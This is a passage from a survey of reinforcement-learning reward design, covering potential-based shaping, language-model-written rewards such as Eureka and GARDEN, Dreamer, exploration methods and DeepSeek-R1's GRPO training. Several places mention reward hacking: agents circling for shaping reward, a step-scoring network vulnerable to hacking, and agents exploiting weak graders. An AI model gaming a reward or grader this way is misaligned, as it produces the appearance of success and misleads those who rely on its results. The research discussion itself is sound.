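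The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, but many designers want to improve it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to changing potentials in 2012. The sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes if each reward adds the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives and subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent was there. The amount added for entering a state then cancels the amount later subtracted for leaving it.

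Agents that learn from stored experience can easily break this rule. Suppose the potential of S1 has risen from 3 to 4 during training. If the program updates the reward for arriving at S1 but keeps the old penalty for leaving it, a lap from S0 to S1 and back earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.9 instead of nothing, so the agent can again gain reward by going in circles. Recalculating both the reward and the penalty with the newest potential avoids this, but Bahrpeyma notes that the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems, and no theorem describes how well it learns from them.

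Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the points where theory and practice diverge. Many programs rescale or clip rewards to keep training stable. If a program multiplies all rewards by one fixed number, the bonuses still cancel, but clipping can stop them from cancelling. For example, suppose an agent climbs ten steps that each raise the potential by 1, then falls back to the start and loses 10. If the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the agent loses only 1 for the fall and gains a net 9 on each round, ignoring discounting. A scale that changes during training causes a milder form of the same problem.

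Finally, the theorem is about which policies are best, not what a particular network will learn. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to every potential, which in theory makes no difference, measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep RL. A constant c changes the reward for an ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c, which can make actions look better or worse than the network's initial estimates. With a potential-based reward, a robot arm would gain nothing over a whole episode from tipping a block over, but it could still learn to tip the block before it learns to lift it.

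Researchers have found other safe forms of shaping by assuming more about the bonus. Many agents receive a bonus for visiting new states, but this bonus usually does not fit the 1999 formula. One method that Bahrpeyma reviews records these bonuses and subtracts them before the episode ends, so they guide exploration without adding to the total reward.

Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2022 that potential-based shaping was rare in practice despite its guarantee, and that most designers used hand-made rewards that could bias the result. One likely reason is that many terms in a robot's reward, such as penalties on jerky movement or wasted energy, are meant to change which policy is best rather than to help the agent find it. Potential-based terms cannot change which policy is best, so designers have to put these preferences into the task's own reward, which the guarantee does not cover.

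### Rewards written by language models

Automation addresses the labour of designing rewards, which practitioners mostly do by trial and error. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on the language model GPT-4. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words and the program code that defines the environment's variables, but not the existing reward. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
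2. PPO trains a policy with each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A separate measure of success scores the trained policies. In the tasks with two robot hands, it simply records whether the hands completed the task.
4. The system takes the best candidate and gives GPT-4 a written summary of how each part of the reward, and the success score, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the loop starts again.

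The summary is included because a success score alone does not show why a reward failed. If one term barely changed during training, for instance, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. In one example, where a hand turns an object, GPT-4 made the rotation term steeper, rewrote the term for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. A human designer would otherwise have to make these adjustments.

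For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five iterations each, which produced up to 400 candidate rewards. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. A simulated hand trained with Eureka's rewards on a series of progressively harder tasks also learned to spin a pen, which manually designed rewards had not achieved.

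The comparison used training settings tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But it also favoured Eureka, which chose its rewards using the same success measure that decided the comparison, while the human rewards stayed as published. Even so, a 2023 language model could do much of the work of designing rewards, given a simulator fast enough to test hundreds of attempts.

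The 1999 theorem does not cover these rewards. Eureka's programs replace the task's reward, so Bahrpeyma classes them as reward replacement, not shaping. The programs can take any form, so they can contain loopholes like the bicycle's. Protection against these loopholes comes from the success measure, which, if it measures what the designer wants, gives a low score to a policy that collects reward without doing the task.

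Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, combine automation with the theorem. Their system shows a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, two images from the agent's experience and a short description of the goal. The model chooses the image that looks closer to the goal. From many such choices, a neural network learns to score images, with the probability of preferring image i to image j set to

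exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)]

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. The system squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses the result as the potential. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the agent still gains at least 0.1 on the final step. States that end an episode have a potential of zero, and the system recalculates the bonuses in stored experience whenever the network changes.

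An earlier system used a similar network directly as the reward, so a mistaken preference could teach the agent the wrong task. In the new system, a mistake should only slow learning, so Müller and Kudenko could use small models that need less computing power but make more mistakes. Agents still learned faster on simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. The guarantee has the same weaknesses as those for other changing potentials, particularly with stored experience and neural networks. But the design is attractive because the unreliable model supplies only hints and the task's own reward still defines success.

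### One reward for many scenarios

Eureka searched for a new reward for every task. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tested whether a language model can write one reward program that also works in unseen scenarios. The tests used two families of simulated teamwork: Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, and SMAX, in which one team of units fights another. For each family, GPT-6.1 Sol developed a reward program on three scenarios. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train agents from scratch on two others.

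The model could read the code, examine recordings of the agents, write its own analysis programs and run trial training. In one kitchen, it found that the cooks had left the second of two pots empty throughout eight recorded episodes. It wrote a reward that took account of demand and shared the credit for some of the work, and the cooks began to use both pots. In a battle of five units against six, agents trained with its first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 evaluation episodes. After studying combat records, the model removed the reward for each unit's own survival and changed several other terms, and agents trained with the new version won 238.

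On the unseen kitchens, the frozen reward raised the task return by 58.2 and 52.5 per cent over the environment's default shaped reward. The table gives the percentage of unseen battles won, averaged over ten training seeds, and the number of calls to the language model during the search:

| Reward | 10 against 11 units | 10 random units a side | Mean | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 | – |
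| Eureka-style revision | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 18 |
| Fixed training reports | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 | 155 |

The reward from the Eureka-style search did slightly worse than the default in the random battles, so a generated reward does not always transfer. GARDEN's advantage over the other two methods is less certain than it looks from the ten seeds, because Urgun ran only one search with each method, and another search might have found a better or worse reward. GARDEN also used far more model calls.

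The improvement over the default reward is much larger, at least in the uneven battle. It weakens the argument that human labour must grow with the number of tasks, because one search served several scenarios and nobody wrote a new reward for the unseen ones. But the unseen scenarios were new layouts and team sizes in familiar games, and the two families needed separate reward programs. The agents' skill did not transfer either, since every scenario required a new policy trained from scratch.

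### Does the designer still supply the solution?

The main objection to potential-based shaping is that a good potential is almost the solution itself. If the potential is V*, the best action in any state is the one with the highest immediate shaped reward, so a designer who can write down V* hardly needs reinforcement learning. In the combination lock with gamma equal to 1, for example, V* is 1 as long as all the choices so far have been right and 0 after the first mistake, so the designer has to know the combination to calculate it.

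Defenders reply that a useful potential can be far from V*. The distance to the goal helped in the grid worlds even though it did not describe a route, and the analysis by Gupta and colleagues holds even when estimates are wrong by a large factor. Some potentials also require no human insight. A planning program can derive a rough distance to the goal if the task has a formal description of its actions and their effects. People can often recognise progress in tasks they could not program a robot to do, and Müller and Kudenko's results suggest that small vision-language models can recognise it too.

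This reply works for tasks with visible signs of progress. It fails for the lock, which looks the same after 19 right choices as after 19 wrong ones. It is also weaker where the signs are misleading. If the only route through a maze first leads away from the goal, a potential based on distance penalizes the agent for every step of the detour. The best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it within any practical amount of training. In theory, then, the premise that errors in a hint must corrupt the result is false for potential-based shaping, but in practice a bad enough hint can still make training fail.

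Critics of automation can object that a person must still supply a measure of success. Eureka needs one to compare its candidates, GARDEN selects its reward by the task's own return, and Müller and Kudenko's system keeps the task's own reward alongside the potential. But recognising success is usually easier than describing how to achieve it. Checking whether a robot has handed over an object takes a few lines of code, whereas a reward that teaches the handover may need many carefully weighted terms.

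A success measure can also be too sparse to guide the search. If none of the 16 candidate rewards produces a single success, a yes-or-no measure gives all of them the same score. Eureka's summaries help because they include whether parts of the reward improved, and the language model's general knowledge makes its first drafts much better than random guesses. If the model has no useful knowledge of a task, however, the search for a reward would have the same difficulty as the agent's own search for the combination.

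For many tasks, nobody has written a measure of success. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models construct one for office work, such as preparing a report from a spreadsheet. The models use the instructions and a few initial attempts to list what a good result requires, then turn each requirement into a check. One check might recalculate a completion rate from the original rows and find that it is 78 per cent, not the 92 per cent in the report. The system then tests the checks on correct, faulty and borderline examples, repairs them, and does not change them while the agent uses them.

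Feng and colleagues compared the results with those of hidden benchmark graders. On two sets of tasks, the constructed measure did not reverse the grader's order for 82.3 and 80.5 per cent of output pairs. When the agent used the checks to revise and select its work, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs rose from 45.0 to 54.0 per cent on one set and from 78.4 to 83.7 per cent on the other.

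This is some evidence that an agent could assess its own work on tasks for which nobody has prepared a reward. But the measure misranked almost one pair in five, and language models also supplied the labels used to test the checks, so the tests could miss a misunderstanding that the models share. Feng and colleagues did not use the measure for RL training, where such errors would matter much more because agents learn to exploit weaknesses in a grader.

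## The view that simple rewards suffice with better algorithms and richer environments

Some researchers think designers should put their effort into learning algorithms and environments instead of adding hints to the reward. They expect a plain reward to be enough if the agent learns well and its environment gives it enough to learn from.

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a reward. Their example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them. None of these abilities needs a separate reward, because the squirrel needs them all to relieve its hunger in its environment.

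A designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues made the stronger claim that abilities will appear under many rewards that don't directly target them. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. If so, the choice of reward would matter little in a rich enough environment.

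This claim describes what the best policy would look like, which may be very hard to find. Silver and colleagues also conjectured that powerful agents would find it in practice by trial and error. They offered no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accepted that learning will fail in some artificial environments, which include the combination lock.

The main example for this view is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero became strong at all of them by maximising wins, and it discovered new opening sequences.

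Self-play partly explains why such a sparse reward was enough. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins about half its decisive games, so the result is informative from the start, and the opponent improves as the agent does. AlphaZero was also given the rules, so it could search ahead before each move and train its policy towards the moves the search selected, which gave it something to learn from every position. The lock, by contrast, has no easier version to practise on, and searching ahead reveals nothing until it happens to reach the full combination.

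### Objections to a single reward

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat complained that the hypothesis was too vague to mean much and that its authors kept restating it instead of offering specific evidence for it. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a defender can blame any failure on a poor algorithm or an overly simple environment.

A more technical reply came from Vamplew and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They disputed the assumption that a reward can be a single number, or scalar, and argued for a vector with a separate number for each objective. Suppose a cleaning robot can follow one of three policies, with these scores for speed and care:

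| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

Many owners would choose the balanced policy, but no weighted average of the two scores ranks it first. Its average is 4 under any weighting, while at least one of the extreme policies averages 5 or more. A defender of scalar rewards can answer that the robot could be rewarded at the end of each episode with the lower of its two scores, which gives the balanced policy 4 and the others 0. This reward is still a single number, but it gives the robot less to learn from than separate feedback on speed and care.

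In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) applied the argument to the safety of artificial general intelligence. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can adjust more easily when its owner's priorities change. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions that goals must meet for a scalar reward to represent them. One is that the person setting the goal can rank any two outcomes, which people with conflicting values may be unable to do.

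The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a different problem, in which one reward has to guide two decisions. For example, a young bird has to learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising. If its reward rises with the quality of the song, it learns to sing well. But the reward for practising is then lowest when the bird is a beginner and most needs to practise, and an accomplished singer has a reason to keep singing when it should be looking for food.

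These objections don't apply to AlphaZero, because its only goal was to win. They matter more for a general agent, which has to serve many people who each have several goals.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extended the case to agents that act in the real world. They argued that high-quality human data is running out and that agents will have to generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks each step.

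Some proponents of this view want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject a good idea, whereas people who eat the cake can report whether they liked it. Costs, exam results, heart rates and energy use could also serve as rewards.

Silver and Sutton also suggest replacing a single fixed reward with a neural network that combines signals according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then change the combination if the user is dissatisfied. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, since the combination can change, although the agent still maximises one number. It also brings back some of the work of designing rewards, because a network that chooses the wrong signals will reward the wrong behaviour. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver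 has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas.

### How Dreamer learns in imagination

AlphaZero knew the rules of its games, but most agents have to discover how their environment works. Dreamer does this with a learned world model. It also has a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which is the policy. All three train together in a loop:

1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the program stores the observations, actions and rewards.
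2. The world model trains on stored sequences. It compresses each image into a short code and keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. From the memory alone, it learns to predict the next code. From the memory and the code together, it learns to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.
3. Starting from a stored situation, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts what follows. They repeat this for about 15 steps, using only the codes, so the model does not have to draw any images.
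4. The critic learns to predict the returns of these imagined sequences. The actor learns to favour actions that did better than the critic expected.

Fifteen steps are too few to reach many rewards, so the critic's estimate, v, stands in for what lies beyond them. The target return at each step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where c is the predicted chance that the episode continues. The setting λ, at 0.95, gives most of the weight to the imagined sequence and the rest to the critic.

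Hafner and colleagues tested which signals mattered by preventing some of them from influencing the world model's representations. On 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on predicting rewards and values. This partly answers Karpathy's complaint that RL learns through a straw, because a 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers that the agent can learn from before its first success. The agent still needs a reward to learn which predicted outcomes to pursue.

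### One set of hyperparameters for 150 tasks

Rewards may be a single point at a time in one game and thousands in another. If a network learns by reducing its squared error, larger targets produce larger updates, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin training on the other. Dreamer uses three main techniques to avoid retuning.

**Squashing large values.** Dreamer transforms numerical observations, such as a robot's joint speeds, with the function

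symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It treats negative numbers the same way and leaves values close to zero almost unchanged.

The network predicts a reward or a return by assigning probabilities to a fixed series of values, which are close together near zero and far apart elsewhere. Its prediction is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. Training splits the target between the two nearest values. If these were 6 and 10, a return of 7 would become 75 per cent on 6 and 25 per cent on 10. The size of the update depends on the probabilities, so a return of 100,000 does not cause a larger update than a return of 1.

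Dreamer's actor receives a small bonus for varying its actions, which large returns would outweigh. Dreamer therefore divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, a range that ignores rare extremes. It never divides by less than 1, because an agent that had found almost no reward would then magnify tiny prediction errors and treat them as real differences between actions.

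With these techniques, Dreamer matched or beat specialised algorithms on eight benchmarks containing more than 150 tasks, and it beat PPO with fixed hyperparameters on all eight. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

The configuration was not completely fixed. Hafner and colleagues set the replay ratio, which determines how much the agent trains on each step of experience, according to how much experience each benchmark allowed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists ratios from 32 to 1,024 and a smaller network for robot control. People still had to make these choices, though they are easier than a full hyperparameter search.

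### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer is best known for learning to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. To find them, the player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig, in a world that is different every time.

The agent earned rewards for obtaining items needed on the way to a diamond, though Hafner and colleagues call the rewards sparse. In each episode, it received 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items. These were three pickaxes (of wood, stone and iron), four simpler wooden items (a log, a plank, a stick and a crafting table), cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot and the diamond itself. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored.

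This reward is dense in the sense used here because it ranks failed attempts. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe but finds no diamond earns about 11, and one that only cuts wood earns about 1. The list came from an earlier competition, so nobody tuned it for Dreamer, and it doesn't specify how to find or make anything. The agent had to learn, for instance, to collect several logs although only the first earned a reward. But the list does reward milestones along the route to the diamond.

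Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster. In the normal game, the player has to hold down a button for up to 400 steps to break a block of wood. An agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

All ten of Dreamer's training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while the best rival algorithms got only as far as the iron pickaxe. By the end of training, however, Dreamer found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes (Hafner et al., 2023). The first diamond took around nine days of continuous play, according to Scientific American (2025), whereas expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. The result is strong evidence that a general algorithm can follow a long series of milestones without being tuned for the task, but it does not show that the agent could have learned from a reward for the diamond alone.

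### Later systems with fixed settings

Dreamer learns its world model by reconstructing images, so the model may fail to capture a small object, which contributes few pixels to the reconstruction error, even if that object is the robot's target. Other methods avoid reconstruction by training on altered copies of each image, but the designer has to choose alterations that suit the task. Shifting an image can push a small object out of view, and changing the colours is harmful if the task depends on colour.

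*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removed both. Its agent compares features of the current image with features computed from the world model's internal state. Training pushes the correlation between matching features towards 1, so the state keeps the information in the image. It also pushes the correlation between different features towards 0, so they don't all encode the same thing.

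With one main configuration, R2-Dreamer was competitive with Dreamer and TD-MPC2 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and it trained 1.59 times faster than Dreamer. It did substantially better on a new set of tasks with very small objects, including one where the target is a third of its usual size. R2-Dreamer removes another task-dependent choice, although every task still had its own reward.

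R2-Dreamer and Dreamer train a separate agent for each task. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single agent for all of them. Their starting model, UniZero, quickly mastered simple Atari games such as Pong, but its performance on harder ones such as Seaquest improved and then collapsed. During the collapse, a growing share of the network's units stopped responding, which is a sign of plasticity loss. Pu and colleagues replaced part of the network with smaller "expert" networks, only some of which are active for any input, so that tasks interfere less with one another. The new model, ScaleZero, performed about as well as single-task agents across 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks and 4 text adventures. It had trained on all of these tasks, so the result doesn't show whether its skill would transfer to new ones.

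### Finding distant rewards without hints

A good world model does not guarantee that an agent will find a reward. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Dreamer scored 1,852, compared with 4,753 for a human player. On Pitfall, it scored 0, compared with 6,464 for the human. Both games require long series of precise moves between rewards. Researchers have developed several general methods for tackling such problems without hints written for each task.

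**Hindsight experience replay**, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels failed attempts as successes at a different goal. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. If it tries to push a puck to point A and the puck stops at point B, the program stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal and a reward for success. The agent learns how to move the puck to B, and after many such attempts it can aim for A.

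In one test, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a given pattern by flipping one bit at a time. Ordinary DQN failed with more than 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it succeeded with 50. A simulated robot arm also learned to push and slide objects using this method and only a success-or-failure reward. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance to the goal instead, the agent failed on all the tasks.

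The method works when goals are states that the agent can reach and recognise. It doesn't solve the combination lock, because an agent could learn to enter any sequence and still not know which one opens the lock. It can also mislead an agent when chance decides the outcome, by treating a lucky result as evidence of a good action.

**Novelty bonuses** reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small environment, the program can count visits to each state and add a bonus to the reward, such as 1/√N for the Nth visit. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so in 2018 Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation as a substitute for counting. One network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can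 serve as the bonus.

This agent scored about 8,200 on Montezuma's Revenge, well above the human score, but it made no progress on Pitfall. Novelty helps when new places tend to lead towards the reward, as new rooms do in Montezuma's Revenge, but it helps little in a large environment where most new places are useless. Some bonuses also attract agents to noise, such as a television showing random pictures, because the noise never becomes predictable.

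**Go-Explore**, by Ecoffet and colleagues, addresses another weakness of novelty bonuses. An agent may use up the bonus along a promising route, wander off and never find its way back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones by shrinking the screen image to a few coarse pixels. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it directly and explores from there. After finding a high-scoring route, it trains a policy to follow that route despite random disturbances.

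The version of Go-Explore published in 2021 scored about 44,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,000 on Pitfall without knowledge specific to either game. But it used billions of frames, compared with Dreamer's 200 million, and it returned to earlier situations by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot cannot do in the physical world. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back to a chosen situation, which avoids this problem but gives the agent another skill to learn. Neither version would help with the lock, because the archive would fill up with equally promising sequences.

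### What must already exist

Supporters of simple rewards concede that their successes came under favourable conditions. Silver and Sutton write that earlier RL agents mastered simulated problems with one precisely defined reward but did not move on to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. AlphaZero could play about 44 million games of chess against itself because each game required only computing time. By contrast, a fitness assistant rewarded once a month would get 12 rewards a year from each user.

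A simple reward can also be frequent. Silver and colleagues write that in long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", so a person or something in the environment has to provide that feedback. Their pebble collector earns a reward for every pebble, and Dreamer's Minecraft agent earned one for every new item on the list.

Outside simulators, gathering the experience may be the hardest part. Zhu points out that real environments may lack an accurate simulator and may not allow attempts that are easy to run and reset. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, similarly notes that letting a half-trained policy control a physical robot is often impractical, because people have to keep it safe, reset the scene and provide rewards. Dreamer 4 therefore learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without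 practising in the game.

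## The view that pretraining does the work shaping used to do

Many researchers who train language models think RL was fragile mainly because its agents started with no prior knowledge. A model pretrained on human text already makes sensible attempts at many tasks. If some of those attempts succeed, the model can learn from a reward based only on the outcome, without the reward shaping that an untrained agent needs.

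Shaping puts knowledge into the reward, usually for one task at a time, while pretraining puts it into the starting policy for many tasks at once. But the two can work in similar ways, since Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping can have the same effect as starting with better value estimates.

### From LeCun's cake to DeepSeek-R1

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known illustration of this idea in a 2016 lecture. If intelligence were a cake, he said, unsupervised learning would be the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Unsupervised learning means predicting some parts of the data from others, without labels. LeCun estimated that it provides millions of bits of information per example, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits from a label and a few bits from an occasional reward. Language models do this kind of learning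 in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next piece of text.

In 2018, Irpan described several plausible futures for the field, including one in which RL is used only as a fine-tuning step. His example was the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from human games before RL improved it. He thought a starting point suited to the real world would be very hard to design, and he was willing to accept one that would slow learning on unrealistic tasks.

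The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far pretraining could replace shaping in language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models built from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, without any supervised examples of how to reason. R1, which DeepSeek intended for the public, also went through several supervised stages.

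R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward was a verifiable reward, based on tests for code and on the known answer for other problems. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched and 0 if it did not.
- The format reward was for writing the reasoning between two markers, ahead of the answer.

Neither part of the reward judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding intermediate steps, the kind of dense reward that RL from scratch often needs. It abandoned this approach because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and because the network that scored the steps was vulnerable to reward hacking.

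R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, answering 32 questions 16 times each in every step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised this to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward had no term for either habit. A hyperparameter change also contributed, as accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

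Guo, Yang and colleagues conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They think bringing it out requires hard questions, a reliable checking program and enough computing power, rather than large numbers of human-written solutions. One AI researcher called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

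### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without PPO's value network. For a language model, that second network is usually about as large as the model itself. It also has to predict the final result from a half-written answer, which the model may later revise or contradict. GRPO instead compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

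1. The current model writes a group of G answers to one question.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This gives each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. The update then works as in PPO, with clipped steps, and every piece of text in an answer shares that answer's advantage. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

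Suppose one of five answers is right. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each wrong answer has −0.5. If four are right, each of them has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has −2. Rare successes and rare failures therefore both have a large effect on the model.

The format reward soon stops mattering under this scheme. Once all the answers in a group follow the format, they all earn the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it.

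GRPO still needs tuning, though less than PPO. In a comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was left at a common default, but came close after tuning. For the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, fifty times the value that worked best in PPO's original tests. A lower value blocked updates for many tokens, and a higher one risked instability.

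### Why the starting model matters

If all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, independently each time, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With five answers and a success rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.01⁵ + 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent it is 33 per cent. The table gives the share of groups that are useless in this way:

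| Success rate | Groups of 5 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% |

An agent that guesses at random on the 20-choice combination lock has a success rate far below the one in the table's top row. With groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 65,500 would contain a success. Pretraining helps by moving a problem from the top of the table towards the middle, where most groups contain both right and wrong answers. The bottom row shows that a problem can also be too easy to be worth practising.

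DeepSeek's early failures fit this account. RL did not meaningfully improve AIME scores for models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked with models of 32 billion parameters and more. But size was not the only factor, because RL also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model with specialised training in mathematics. It reached 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version that its developers had tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning models, so it could not have picked up their style of reasoning from the web.

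### New abilities or better odds?

If RL needs some successes to begin with, it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

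The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises one to 60 per cent and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 2 to 30 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The models trained with RL did better than the models they had started from when each had one attempt, but the starting models did better on every benchmark once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters could solve about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1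 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME, a starting model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessed code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

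They also tested distillation, in which a small model learns from worked answers written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its starting model at every number of attempts, so it had learned to solve problems that the starting model could not. In DeepSeek's own comparison, distillation also produced better results than RL. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6 per cent after learning from R1's answers.

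People who use a model rarely have time for 256 attempts or a way to pick out the right one, so a low pass@256 matters less to them than it may seem. Improving a model's success rate on small steps can also give it a new ability on a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 70 per cent of the time completes all of them about once in 1,250 tries. At 95 per cent per step, it completes them 36 per cent of the time. The tests by Yue and colleagues used problems with a single answer, so they could not detect this kind of gain. They also left open whether more RL, or tasks that require many rounds of interaction, would let models do things they could not do before RL.

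Researchers at Nvidia replied within weeks with *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference copy so that the model could keep changing. The trained model solved some puzzles that its starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks the range of solvable problems still shrank. The starting model had also learned from R1's answers, so the experiment did not test RL on a model that had only been pretrained.

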